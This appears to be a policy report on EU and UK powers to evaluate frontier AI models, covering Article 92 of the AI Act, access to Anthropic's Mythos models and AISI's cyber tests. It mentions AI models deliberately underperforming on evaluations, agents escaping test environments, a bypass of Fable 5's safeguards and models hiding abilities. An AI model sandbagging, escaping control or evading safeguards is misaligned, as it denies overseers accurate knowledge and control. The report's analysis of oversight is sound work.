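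On the wide reading, the longer list only explains what "further appropriate technical means and tools" covers. Uuk welcomed the list because it reduces the risk of long court battles over access. His submission cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its tests could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. If officials could use only an interface, they would often have to add the same warning.

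The wide reading is more convincing on access to the model. Even BSA describes the wording of Article 92(3) as deliberately open-ended, and the legislators named source code, so they accepted that officials might see some of a company's most closely guarded material. The weights are part of the model, so it would be strange if a right of access to the model always excluded them. The comparison with the Code is weak because the Code deals with evaluators that companies choose, and a regulator may need more access than those evaluators do.

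A demand for weights could still be unlawful. If officials could answer their question through an interface, demanding a copy of the weights would be hard to describe as appropriate. A court would therefore be more likely to reject a particular request than to strike out the whole list.

Neither reading fits the logging clause well, because switching off logging is not a means of access. BSA says the clause has "no textual basis" in Article 92. The Commission's best answer is Article 92(6), which requires it to set the detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluations. A rule keeping a test confidential could count as one of these conditions.

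### Switching off the developer's logs

When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's machines, the developer can usually record every question and answer. Under the logging clause, the Commission may require a provider to disable any measure that could track or record the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary to ensure the integrity and confidentiality" of the evaluation.

The clause addresses the risk that a provider with a record of the questions could train the next version of its model on them. The Future of Life Institute also worried that providers might monitor a test and adapt the model's behaviour during it. In a compliance case, a provider would be able to tell from the questions which breach officials suspected.

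But the same logs can reveal misuse. Without them, the developer might have no record of an official running tests unrelated to the stated purpose, or of a thief using the official's account to copy the weights. CCIA Europe argued that disabling logs conflicts with the provider's duty under Article 55 to protect its model, and could also breach rules that data protection, cybersecurity or financial authorities enforce.

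If an AI agent escaped during an EU test with the logs switched off, investigators might not be able to work out what it had done. Anthropic and METR both needed transcripts to investigate the 2026 break-ins. The regulation does not expressly require the Commission to keep its own record.

Officials could avoid much of the conflict by distinguishing logs of questions and answers, which reveal the content of a test, from security logs, which record which account connected, when, and how much data left the system. Security logs reveal much less about the test, and a security team would need them to detect a theft. The clause is broad enough to cover both kinds of log, but the Commission would struggle to show that switching off the security logs was necessary for an ordinary interface test.

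The case for disabling logs is weakest where officials have access to the weights, because a thief could do the most damage with that access. Officials could often keep their questions private by other means, such as running the model in an environment that the developer cannot read. CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments that preserve logging, and BSA proposed a logging protocol that both sides agree in advance. A third party could also hold encrypted logs and open them only if something goes wrong. The Commission could adopt any of these without changing the regulation, because the clause allows logs to be disabled but does not require it.

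The Commission might not be able to keep its test questions secret. If it based preliminary findings on its tests, the provider would be entitled to the documents mentioned in those findings, with confidential information removed. The Commission would have to reveal enough for the provider to defend itself, and might then need new questions for the next evaluation.

### Independent experts

To find independent experts, the Commission can invite applications and keep a standing list of suitable people, use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

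CCIA Europe objected to the Commission appointing experts directly from the panel, partly because the Act does not task the panel with conducting evaluations. That argument is hard to reconcile with Article 92, which expressly allows such appointments. CCIA Europe's concern about impartiality is more persuasive. A panel member who had helped write an alert about a model might be reluctant to conclude that the alert was wrong, so the Commission would do better to appoint someone who had not worked on it.

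Experts must be independent of AI providers. To judge this, the Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert had a contract with the provider or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission also considers earlier appointments to evaluate models on its behalf.

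The Future of Life Institute found the draft weaker than the rules at other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency excludes people who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests over five years. The institute also said that a focus on contracts can miss research funding, advisory board seats and free computing. METR, for example, used free computing from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The final regulation now requires a declaration of interest, but it does not bar experts from joining a provider straight after an evaluation, although the institute had wanted a 12-month ban.

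Very strict rules would be hard to apply at first, because most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for or with a developer. The Future of Life Institute accepted this and proposed letting people move directly from industry into evaluation until August 2028 if they gave up their current ties, with tighter rules after that. The Commission's flexible test has a similar effect, but it leaves more to the Commission's judgement and gives companies more to dispute.

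Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has suitable security protocols or access to them. Experts must keep these protocols in place, protect confidential information and observe professional secrecy. The draft had required the Commission only to take an expert's protocols into account. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to verify them and to require experts to delete their data afterwards. The final text requires an assessment but does not expressly require deletion.

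A provider can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations", for example that the expert was involved in a lawsuit against the company or has ties to a rival. The Commission may end the appointment on this basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. The clause refers to the wrong paragraph of the regulation, which a company's lawyers could raise in a dispute.

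### The provider's rights

Most of the procedural rights apply when the Commission is considering a fine, so they give less help to a company that objects to a request for access. It receives the Commission's reasons and a deadline, and it can ask for more time and raise objections to the experts. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners saw a possible breach of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because the draft offered no way to contest the terms of access before complying. A company can still challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts, but it would normally have to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspended the decision. Officials might already have finished the evaluation by the time the court ruled.

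Companies have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. Companies have no right to an oral hearing or an independent hearing officer, although BSA points out that both are standard in EU competition cases. An oral hearing could help in a dispute about how to interpret an experiment, because the company's engineers may explain a result better than its lawyers.

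The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and they cannot show it to their client. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them. This protects material supplied by competitors and complainants, but it can prevent the people who built the model from seeing part of the evidence against their company.

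The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A company therefore cannot avoid a fine by delaying access for a few months.

The regulation does not require the Commission to publish evaluation results, although the Future of Life Institute asked for redacted summaries. An official could find a serious fault and have the company correct it without customers learning of the fault or the correction. Publication would also let outside researchers check whether the AI Office's methods were sound.

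### Blocking a model before a case opens

Under Article 5(3) of the regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it has initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. The regulation sets no maximum duration for the measures.

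Uuk supported the power to order interim measures because a dangerous model can quickly affect all the companies that have built products on it, but his submission criticised the power's limits. He asked the Commission to confirm that the measures could apply to models already on sale, and to allow them after proceedings had begun as well as before. The final text did neither, so the express power seems to end when the Commission opens proceedings. The Commission could probably still order interim measures against a model already on sale, since a ban on release is only one example of what they can include.

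CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the power. It argued that the AI Act and the EU's general law on product checks allow such measures only for AI systems, not for models. It also objected that providers had no right to be heard first. This objection may be less serious than it looks, because EU law generally gives companies this right even where a regulation does not mention it, though officials can shorten the process in an emergency.

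The first objection is stronger, and the regulation's structure supports it. The Commission relied on two provisions of the Act, one about arrangements for evaluations and the other about procedures for fines. An order to keep a model off the market before a fines case has opened is neither an arrangement for evaluations nor a procedure for fines, and the introduction to the regulation does not explain the power.

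Article 5(3) looks more likely to fail in court than any other provision in the regulation. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and that Article 5(3) lets it do this quickly. But a faster procedure also needs a legal basis, so the Commission would be safer using Article 93 whenever it had enough time.

### Staff and the Digital Omnibus

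In July, Stan put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler. Outside experts can add to this capacity, but Christoph points out that the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the office's own team. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

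A thorough evaluation would use much of this capacity. METR needed three people on site for six days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in alone. The AI Office would also have to prepare a legally sound request, protect what it received and keep evidence it could rely on in court. The regulation does not settle who pays for the computing, which could be a large part of the cost.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, changed the AI Act in the summer of 2026, mainly by postponing duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028. The European Commission's consolidated text from late July shows no changes to Article 92, and the start date for enforcement against model providers remained 2 August.

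The package was also meant to give the AI Office more to supervise. In the version under negotiation in May, as Christoph explains, the office would become the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company had developed both. ChatGPT, for example, runs on a model made by its own developer. Under that version, the office would also supervise AI systems within very large online platforms.

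Joint supervision would make it easier to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter, because one authority could examine both. It would also give the office many more products to monitor. Unless its staff grew at the same rate, the office would have less time for the deep evaluations that Article 92 allows.

### No known evaluation by December 2026

On 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He mentioned the Commission's powers to evaluate, restrict and recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By early December, however, the Commission had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, Stanciuc reports, and there is no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation of any other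 provider.

Cornelißen also reports that by 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so its tests show that an EU agency can get access to frontier models, but not that the Commission has used its power to demand access.

The Commission may have good reasons to wait. It was still assessing the companies' answers, and to evaluate compliance it must show that the information it has is insufficient. It could instead open an evaluation of systemic risk immediately, but any dispute over the first request would test several untried rules at once. It can also open proceedings for a fine without first evaluating the model.

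Officials and journalists have also given different accounts of how early the power applies. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But in October an anonymous Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official argued that this had happened with Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny, and the Commission compared such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. On that view, officials could demand access to an unreleased model only after it had caused harm.

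Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, rejected even this position, telling Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as putting it into service. Article 92 does not settle the matter, because it provides access to a "general-purpose AI model" without stating whether this includes models still in development.

The Commission could avoid this argument by evaluating a model that OpenAI or Anthropic already sells in the EU. Officials could check whether the safeguards the company described in its answers work, and whether the model behaves in the way that led to the incidents. They would learn less about the test environments from which the agents escaped, unless the request also covered the infrastructure where the company runs its internal tests. The regulation mentions only the infrastructure that hosts the model, so a company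 could object if it ran those tests on separate infrastructure.

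## Claude Mythos in 2026 and the difference between London and Brussels

In 2026 the UK and the EU both wanted access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. The UK's AISI had no legal right to them but tested the first one before its release in April. The EU got a Mythos model only in September, when ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, received one. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act.

### The restricted release in April

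Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. The company's stated reason, which CMS quotes, was that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic wanted to give software owners a head start in using such a model to find and repair flaws before criminals could use one to break in.

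Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to search important software for flaws. Twelve American technology companies formed the core group and about 40 other organisations got access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Everyone else had to rely on a 244-page model card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling.

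### AISI's evaluation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results six days after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs.

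Each challenge tests a single skill, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. To test models on such an attack, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

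Three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But a single success was enough to show that the model could carry out the whole attack. Its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might do better.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office network, so the failure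 is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The six days show only how quickly AISI published, since it had evaluated the model before its rollout, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026). Publishing quickly was still useful. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) points out that two days later the government sent business leaders an open letter about the risk and what to do about it.

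In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is a clearer advance because no model had finished that simulation before.

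AISI had meanwhile shortened its estimate of how long cyber abilities take to double, from eight months to 4.7. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than even the faster trend predicted. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, an authority that gets a model five months late is studying one that can handle tasks only about half as long as the newest models can.

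### What European authorities had in the spring

In April, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that the BSI had learned something about how the model worked from these talks but had not been able to run any tests. ENISA would not comment on whether it was in contact with Anthropic.

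The AI Office was in a better position to ask for access, because it had held regular technical meetings with Anthropic since August 2025 under the Code of Practice, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. But the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament at a hearing on 6 May that discussions with Anthropic had not led to access. Anthropic had declined to attend the hearing, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

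LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Sioli also told the hearing that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities. Her staff did not have the model, so they could have based this analysis only on documents, conversations and other people's tests. The Commission still relied on British measurements in July, when its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cited AISI's research as evidence of how fast AI's cyber abilities were growing.

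European officials without access to Mythos may have missed less than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, officials could have learned a good deal about the general danger from GPT-5.5, though they could not have used it to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

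### Evaluating a model and using it for defence

Much of the press coverage treated "access to Mythos" as one thing, but European institutions were asking for at least three.

Supervisory access, which AISI had, lets an evaluator judge what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. The evaluator needs to choose its own tests and can run them on simulated networks, preferably using a version of the model with its safeguards off.

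A defender uses the model to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does, and gets a list of repairs to make. The defender needs a version that works well and permission to use it, but does not need to know how Anthropic trained the model or how easily a criminal could misuse it. Project Glasswing provided this kind of access. On 16 April Anthropic said it would extend the programme to British financial institutions within a week (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)), though joining would not have made a bank a supervisor of Anthropic.

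Other institutions mainly needed to know what the model had already found. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had discovered flaws in systems that European banks and governments depend on. Anthropic could have met part of this demand by sharing details of the flaws, without letting anyone in Europe run the model.

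The uses overlap a little. A defender who uses Mythos to find a serious flaw in software has also shown that it can find such flaws. If the defender finds nothing, the software may be sound or the model may have missed something. Neither result shows whether the model would refuse to help a criminal.

### OpenAI's offer in May

Pressure on the Commission grew in May, when 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access to Mythos. OpenAI then offered the Commission a cyber-capable model of its own through George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the discussions for the company. He told the Commission that OpenAI was also contacting member states and that it wanted to make sure European institutions, utilities and infrastructure "are properly defended".

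The Commission described the purpose differently. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 May that access would help the Commission monitor the model's deployment and address "certain security concerns", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). That sounds more like supervision than defence. Regnier could not yet say whether the model would go to ENISA, the AI Office or the Commission department that contains the AI Office. The choice mattered because ENISA could use the model to help protect European networks, whereas the AI Office would need it to check OpenAI's compliance with the Act.

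ENISA ultimately got access to a later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and then to GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. OpenAI had a commercial reason to offer access, as LaCasse describes competitors positioning themselves as alternatives while the EU's access to frontier models was uncertain. Still, OpenAI's offer showed that a developer could give an EU body access to a powerful cyber model before the AI Act's enforcement powers began.

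### Anthropic's offer and the American order in June

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate with Anthropic. Over the following weekend the company told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA would be the first EU body with access to Mythos. On 1 June, however, an ENISA spokesperson said of the model, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed."

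One condition was that the EU set up a secure way to use the model. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the priority was to agree terms and put in place "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access". Dubois and Murgia report that another open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems while ENISA used Mythos.

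Regnier welcomed the offer as a way for the Commission to get "a clear picture of the potential risks" of the model, though the programme on offer was designed for defenders.

On 9 June, before the two sides had settled the terms, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, a version with stronger restrictions, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

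In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The US government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders cannot compare the government's reasons with Anthropic's account.

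The US government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Fortune (2026) reported. All were "trusted" American organisations, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but access to Mythos 5 stayed limited. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic was working with the government to widen it.

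The order's wording also covered AISI, whose staff had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But AISI had access to Mythos 5 by 28 July, when its security team discovered that the model's cyber test had gone wrong. ENISA was still waiting for access at that point.

### What ENISA received in September

On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and "is now testing it". He attributed this to "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026) and did not mention the AI Act.

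Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model's safeguards were on.

Under a restriction to defensive use, ENISA could still measure how many known flaws the model finds in a piece of software, or how often it raises a false alarm. On a strict reading, though, the agency could not try to make the model plan an attack, which AISI did in April. "Testing" may then mean little more than finding out how useful Mythos is to European defenders.

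Some reports overstated the legal significance of the access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* called it one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was designed to create, and cited Article 55 as a power to examine models, but Article 55 only sets duties for providers. The Commission has not said that it used its Article 92 power here.

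There is no public sign that the AI Office has itself tested any version of Mythos. ENISA supports the Commission department to which the office belongs, so it could pass on what it learns if its terms with Anthropic, which are not public, allow that.

The European Commission treats evaluation and defence as separate tasks in its plans. In a July press release, it announced an EU evaluation capacity that is due to operate in 2027 and will support the AI Office's work as a regulator. For defence, the Commission and ENISA are drafting a "blueprint" for how European organisations can get access to cyber-capable models, and they plan to have a secure testing platform by the end of 2026.

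### AISI's skills and relationship with Anthropic

AISI's earlier work with Anthropic is the best explanation for what happened in April. The institute had tested the company's models for two years and had its challenges and simulated networks ready before Mythos arrived, so Anthropic could expect a useful result within weeks. The AI Office's relationship with the company, by contrast, consisted of meetings about compliance.

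AISI also found it easier to hire the right people. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Farrell explains that AISI can pay technical experts double the normal civil service salary by counting the cost as research spending, and has a faster procedure for approving new posts. The AI Office offers its technology specialists yearly contracts, renewable for at most six years. In the summer, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

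Skills don't explain who was allowed to use Mythos for defence. The first Glasswing partners were included because they owned or protected important software, and many European organisations did too. AISI's skills also didn't guarantee it access in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it even though comparable American organisations received the model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

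### The EU's missing powers

The Commission said in May that it could not yet insist on access to Mythos. Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". This described the law accurately, but the lack of a legal power cannot explain why London was ahead, because AISI had no such power either.

The new powers may have helped to conclude the talks. ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers took effect on 2 August, and Anthropic knew that a refusal might lead to a formal demand. But the company had already offered access in June, and the US order alone could explain much of the delay after that. The Commission has not said whether legal pressure played any part, and any pressure there was did not get ENISA the latest version.

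### The model's absence from the EU market

Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market. This was a real obstacle in April, because it was unclear how far the Act applied to unreleased models. Farrell thought the Commission still had some room to act if Anthropic planned to sell the model in the EU. Anthropic strengthened that argument in late May when it said it expected to bring "Mythos-class models" to all its customers within weeks.

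By August the obstacle was much smaller, because Fable 5 was on sale worldwide and Techzine describes it as the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions. The Commission's guidelines count such versions as one model, so the AI Office could have asked to evaluate Fable 5 and also requested the version without those restrictions. Anthropic might have disputed the second request, but the Commission did not have to wait for a general release of Mythos to make it.

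### Security on both sides

A careless user of Mythos could have let attackers get at a powerful hacking tool, so Anthropic had reason to ask for safeguards. When it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing in early June, each had to meet its security requirements before getting access, so it was not singling out the EU.

The EU had its own security worry, because ENISA would be sending an American company information about European systems and their weaknesses if it scanned them with a model running on Anthropic's machines. This problem comes from using the model for defence, since an evaluator can attack a simulated network, as AISI did, without revealing anything about a real one. The EU might have avoided part of the negotiation by asking for evaluation access first.

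Security probably explains some of the delay after 1 June, but not why the Commission was still asking for access in May. Meeting security needs also did not require the Commission's full planned platform, because ENISA began work on Mythos 5 before the platform was due. OpenAI gave ENISA access to Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, which suggests that the agency could by then meet at least one developer's conditions. AISI's July test showed that an experienced institute can also lose control of a model.

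### The influence of the US government

Nothing Anthropic said in April suggests it wanted to keep Mythos from Europe. Dario Amodei told the Financial Times that month that he was keen for allied governments to use the technology for defence. The company declined to comment on the terms it later discussed with the EU, so its reasons for moving slowly in the spring remain unclear.

The American role is much clearer from 12 June, when the order made access for ENISA unlawful until the end of the month, regardless of what Anthropic and the Commission had agreed. Anthropic then worked with Washington on who else could have Mythos 5. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) objects that Europe had no say when the United States shut the models down. Britain had no say either, but AISI was testing Mythos 5 again six weeks before ENISA, which suggests that its established relationship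 still mattered after the order ended.

That advantage had shrunk by September, when neither AISI nor ENISA got access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not explained why, and the White House's request to withhold models from AISI became public only later that month. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute saw the decision as "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The reversal in October is evidence against the strongest version of his prediction.

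The Commission drew a similar lesson from the summer, writing in its July action plan that access to frontier models depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions", as The Record reports, and that providers are often not transparent about how they choose who gets early access. The blueprint it is drafting with ENISA will include "contingency measures" in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. But the action plan has no legal force, and a European contingency plan could not compel an American company to violate a US export order.

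## UK legal powers in force and proposed

No UK regulator has a general power to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Three regulators can demand information or tests from technology companies, but only to enforce online safety, competition or data protection law. In October 2026 the House of Lords added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers create inspection powers for incidents involving AI agents. An inspector could use those powers once people had lost control of an agent. AISI, by contrast, tries to test models before release, but it depends on developers' consent.

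### Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act

Section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom demand "any information that they require" for its online safety work. A company may have to generate the information if it does not already exist. For example, Ofcom could ask how often an image tool had refused a certain kind of request, and the company would have to work out the answer if it had not kept a count.

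The same section lets Ofcom require a company to set up remote access so that officials can watch its systems and algorithms operate in real time, or watch a test or demonstration. This helps Ofcom supervise foreign companies, because its staff can't enter an office in San Francisco. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice, which gives a company time to tighten a filter before officials see it.

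Under section 104, an outside expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person", can examine a possible breach and write a report for Ofcom. The company must help the expert and pay for the work. The AI Office has a similar power to appoint independent experts. Schedule 12 adds powers of entry and inspection, as well as audit notices, which can require a company to let officials onto its premises, show them documents and let them observe how the service runs.

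The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of £10 billion, that would be £1 billion, more than three times the 3% that the Commission could impose under the AI Act. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager. That manager may commit a crime by failing to stop the company from ignoring an information notice.

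The Online Safety Act's powers are extensive, but they apply to online services, not to models as such. The Act mainly covers services where users can encounter each other's content, search engines, and sites that publish pornography. It applies to a frontier developer that runs one of these services, such as Google or a chatbot company whose product searches the web. It probably does not apply to a developer that only sells businesses access to a model through an API, even if the model is dangerous.

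### The competition authority's power to order a test

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which deals with market power, is the UK statute that comes closest to mentioning model testing. Section 69 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) demand information for its work on digital markets, including by making a company "perform a specified demonstration or test". The CMA can also require a company to vary its usual conduct, for example by showing some users a different version of a product so that officials can compare the results.

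The 2024 Act focuses on companies with "strategic market status", which the CMA can give to a very large company with entrenched power in a digital activity. Google and Apple were the first to receive it, in October 2025. Google's status in search covers the AI-written summaries in its results, but the CMA left out the Gemini assistant at that stage.

The CMA could make Google run the same thousand searches with and without AI summaries, to see whether the summaries divert readers from publishers' websites. It would find it much harder to justify testing whether Gemini can break into a company network, because the result would have little bearing on competition in search. The size of a company's market is also a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, since a developer with few customers and no strategic market status could have the most capable cyber model in the world.

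### The Information Commissioner's assessment notices

Section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the Information Commissioner issue an assessment notice to check whether an organisation "has complied or is complying with the data protection legislation". The notice can require the organisation to admit officials to its premises, show them documents and equipment, explain this material, make staff available for interview, and let officials watch it process personal data.

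This power could apply to a frontier developer earlier than Ofcom's can. Developers train models on large amounts of text and images, much of it about identifiable people, and that training counts as processing personal data. The Commissioner might therefore be able to inspect a model before anyone outside the company has used it. UK data protection law can also apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain or monitor their behaviour, though a developer could dispute whether training an unreleased model is closely enough connected to either activity.

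An inspector might reasonably test whether a model repeats people's addresses or medical details from its training data. AISI uses some of the same methods to look for jailbreaks, such as trying many wordings to get past a refusal. But the inspector's assessment would be limited to data protection, so evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be irrelevant unless it also showed a failure to protect personal data.

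### The Grok investigations

Grok, an AI model made by xAI, became the main test of these powers in early 2026. Users of the social network X had asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed, and Grok posted the results on X.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It was examining, among other things, whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to the service, as the Online Safety Act requires. This duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring a safety report before release. Ofcom could demand any such assessment and compare the risks X expected with what happened, and failure to carry out a proper assessment could itself be a breach.

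Ofcom said in February that the way the Act treats chatbots prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. It could investigate the same image from the same model only if the image appeared on a social network. Ofcom continued to ask xAI questions and considered whether the rules on age checks for pornography applied.

On 3 February the Information Commissioner's office opened investigations into both X and xAI, covering whether they had used people's personal data lawfully and built suitable safeguards into Grok. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether the altered version appears on X or only in a private chat. Data protection law therefore covered some of what the Online Safety Act did not, but only because the images showed real people.

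Ministers have since taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content, a minister told MPs in an exchange reproduced on the website Westminster Brief. In the same exchange, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued for compulsory checks before release, pointing out that AISI's pre-release testing "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images".

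The Grok case supports her argument only in part. AISI mainly tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it cannot stop a launch whatever it finds. A legal right to test Grok would have helped only if someone had also tested for this kind of image and been able to require a change. But all the formal investigations began after people had been harmed, and a check before release might have found the fault with a handful of requests.

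### Why the existing powers do not add up to a right to test

A public body can use a power only for the purpose for which Parliament gave it. If Ofcom used an online safety notice to find out whether a model could escape from a test environment, the developer could challenge the notice in court and would probably win. The three regulators could not solve this by working together, because none of them has a duty that covers the question.

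| Regulator | Strongest power over a model | What brings a frontier developer within reach | A question the power does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Watching the system run a test remotely | Running a social network, a search service or another regulated service | Whether an unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack |
| CMA | Ordering a demonstration or test | A connection with the CMA's work on digital markets | Whether the model hides its abilities |
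| Information Commissioner | Inspecting equipment and watching data processing | Processing personal data under UK law | Whether the model can help to make a weapon |

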